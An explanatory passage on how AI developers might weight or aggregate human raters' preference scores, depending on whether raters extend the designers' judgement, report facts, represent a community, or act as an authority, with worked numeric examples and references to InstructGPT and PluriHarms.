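Raters who extend the designers' judgement are all estimating one preference, so their own feelings don't matter and a developer doesn't need to compare them. Suppose the developer has scored some other responses and found that the gaps between Ann's scores, and between Ben's, usually differ from the developer's by about 5 points, while Cam's differ by about 50. If these errors are independent, the standard method weights each rater by 1 divided by the squared error, so Cam counts a hundredth as much as Ann. Ann scores response A 20 points above response C, Ben scores it 10 above, and Cam scores it 100 below. The weighted average puts A 14 points ahead, while the simple average puts it 23 behind. OpenAI's researchers took roughly this view when they trained InstructGPT in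 2022. As Coyne notes, they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they were reluctant to hire labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

When ratings are used as evidence about facts, they should be weighted similarly, but by the rater's accuracy instead of agreement with the designers. Shrinkage and the model of consistent choice both suit these two roles, because in each one all raters are estimating the same thing.

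When a developer wants to measure a community's views, discounting unreliable raters can distort the result. The less consistent participants in PluriHarms saw less harm on average, so giving them less weight would make the community look stricter than it is. It would be better to collect more ratings from inconsistent raters until the noise averages out. Removing raters because they disagree with the majority would be even worse than discounting unreliable ones, since disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.

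Raters' authority depends on who they are, not on how accurate they are. Coyne thinks they need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers must agree to be bound by their answers, so hiring crowdworkers isn't enough. When raters serve as an authority, they have a claim to equal say whether or not Cam feels more strongly, and nobody has to work out what Cam's 100 points mean. The range-normalised sum and majority voting both offer a form of equal say. Voting leaves less room for exaggeration, which matters more when raters know their answers will decide something.

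Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point, and as easier to defend when people vote on many issues and sometimes win. That defence fails for patients who are outvoted on every question about their illness, and Coyne allows giving minority groups extra weight. A developer who grants Cam authority also can't shrink Cam's scores because they are unusual or discard them because they are inconsistent. But the developer can add a "no preference" button so that people without a view don't have to invent one.
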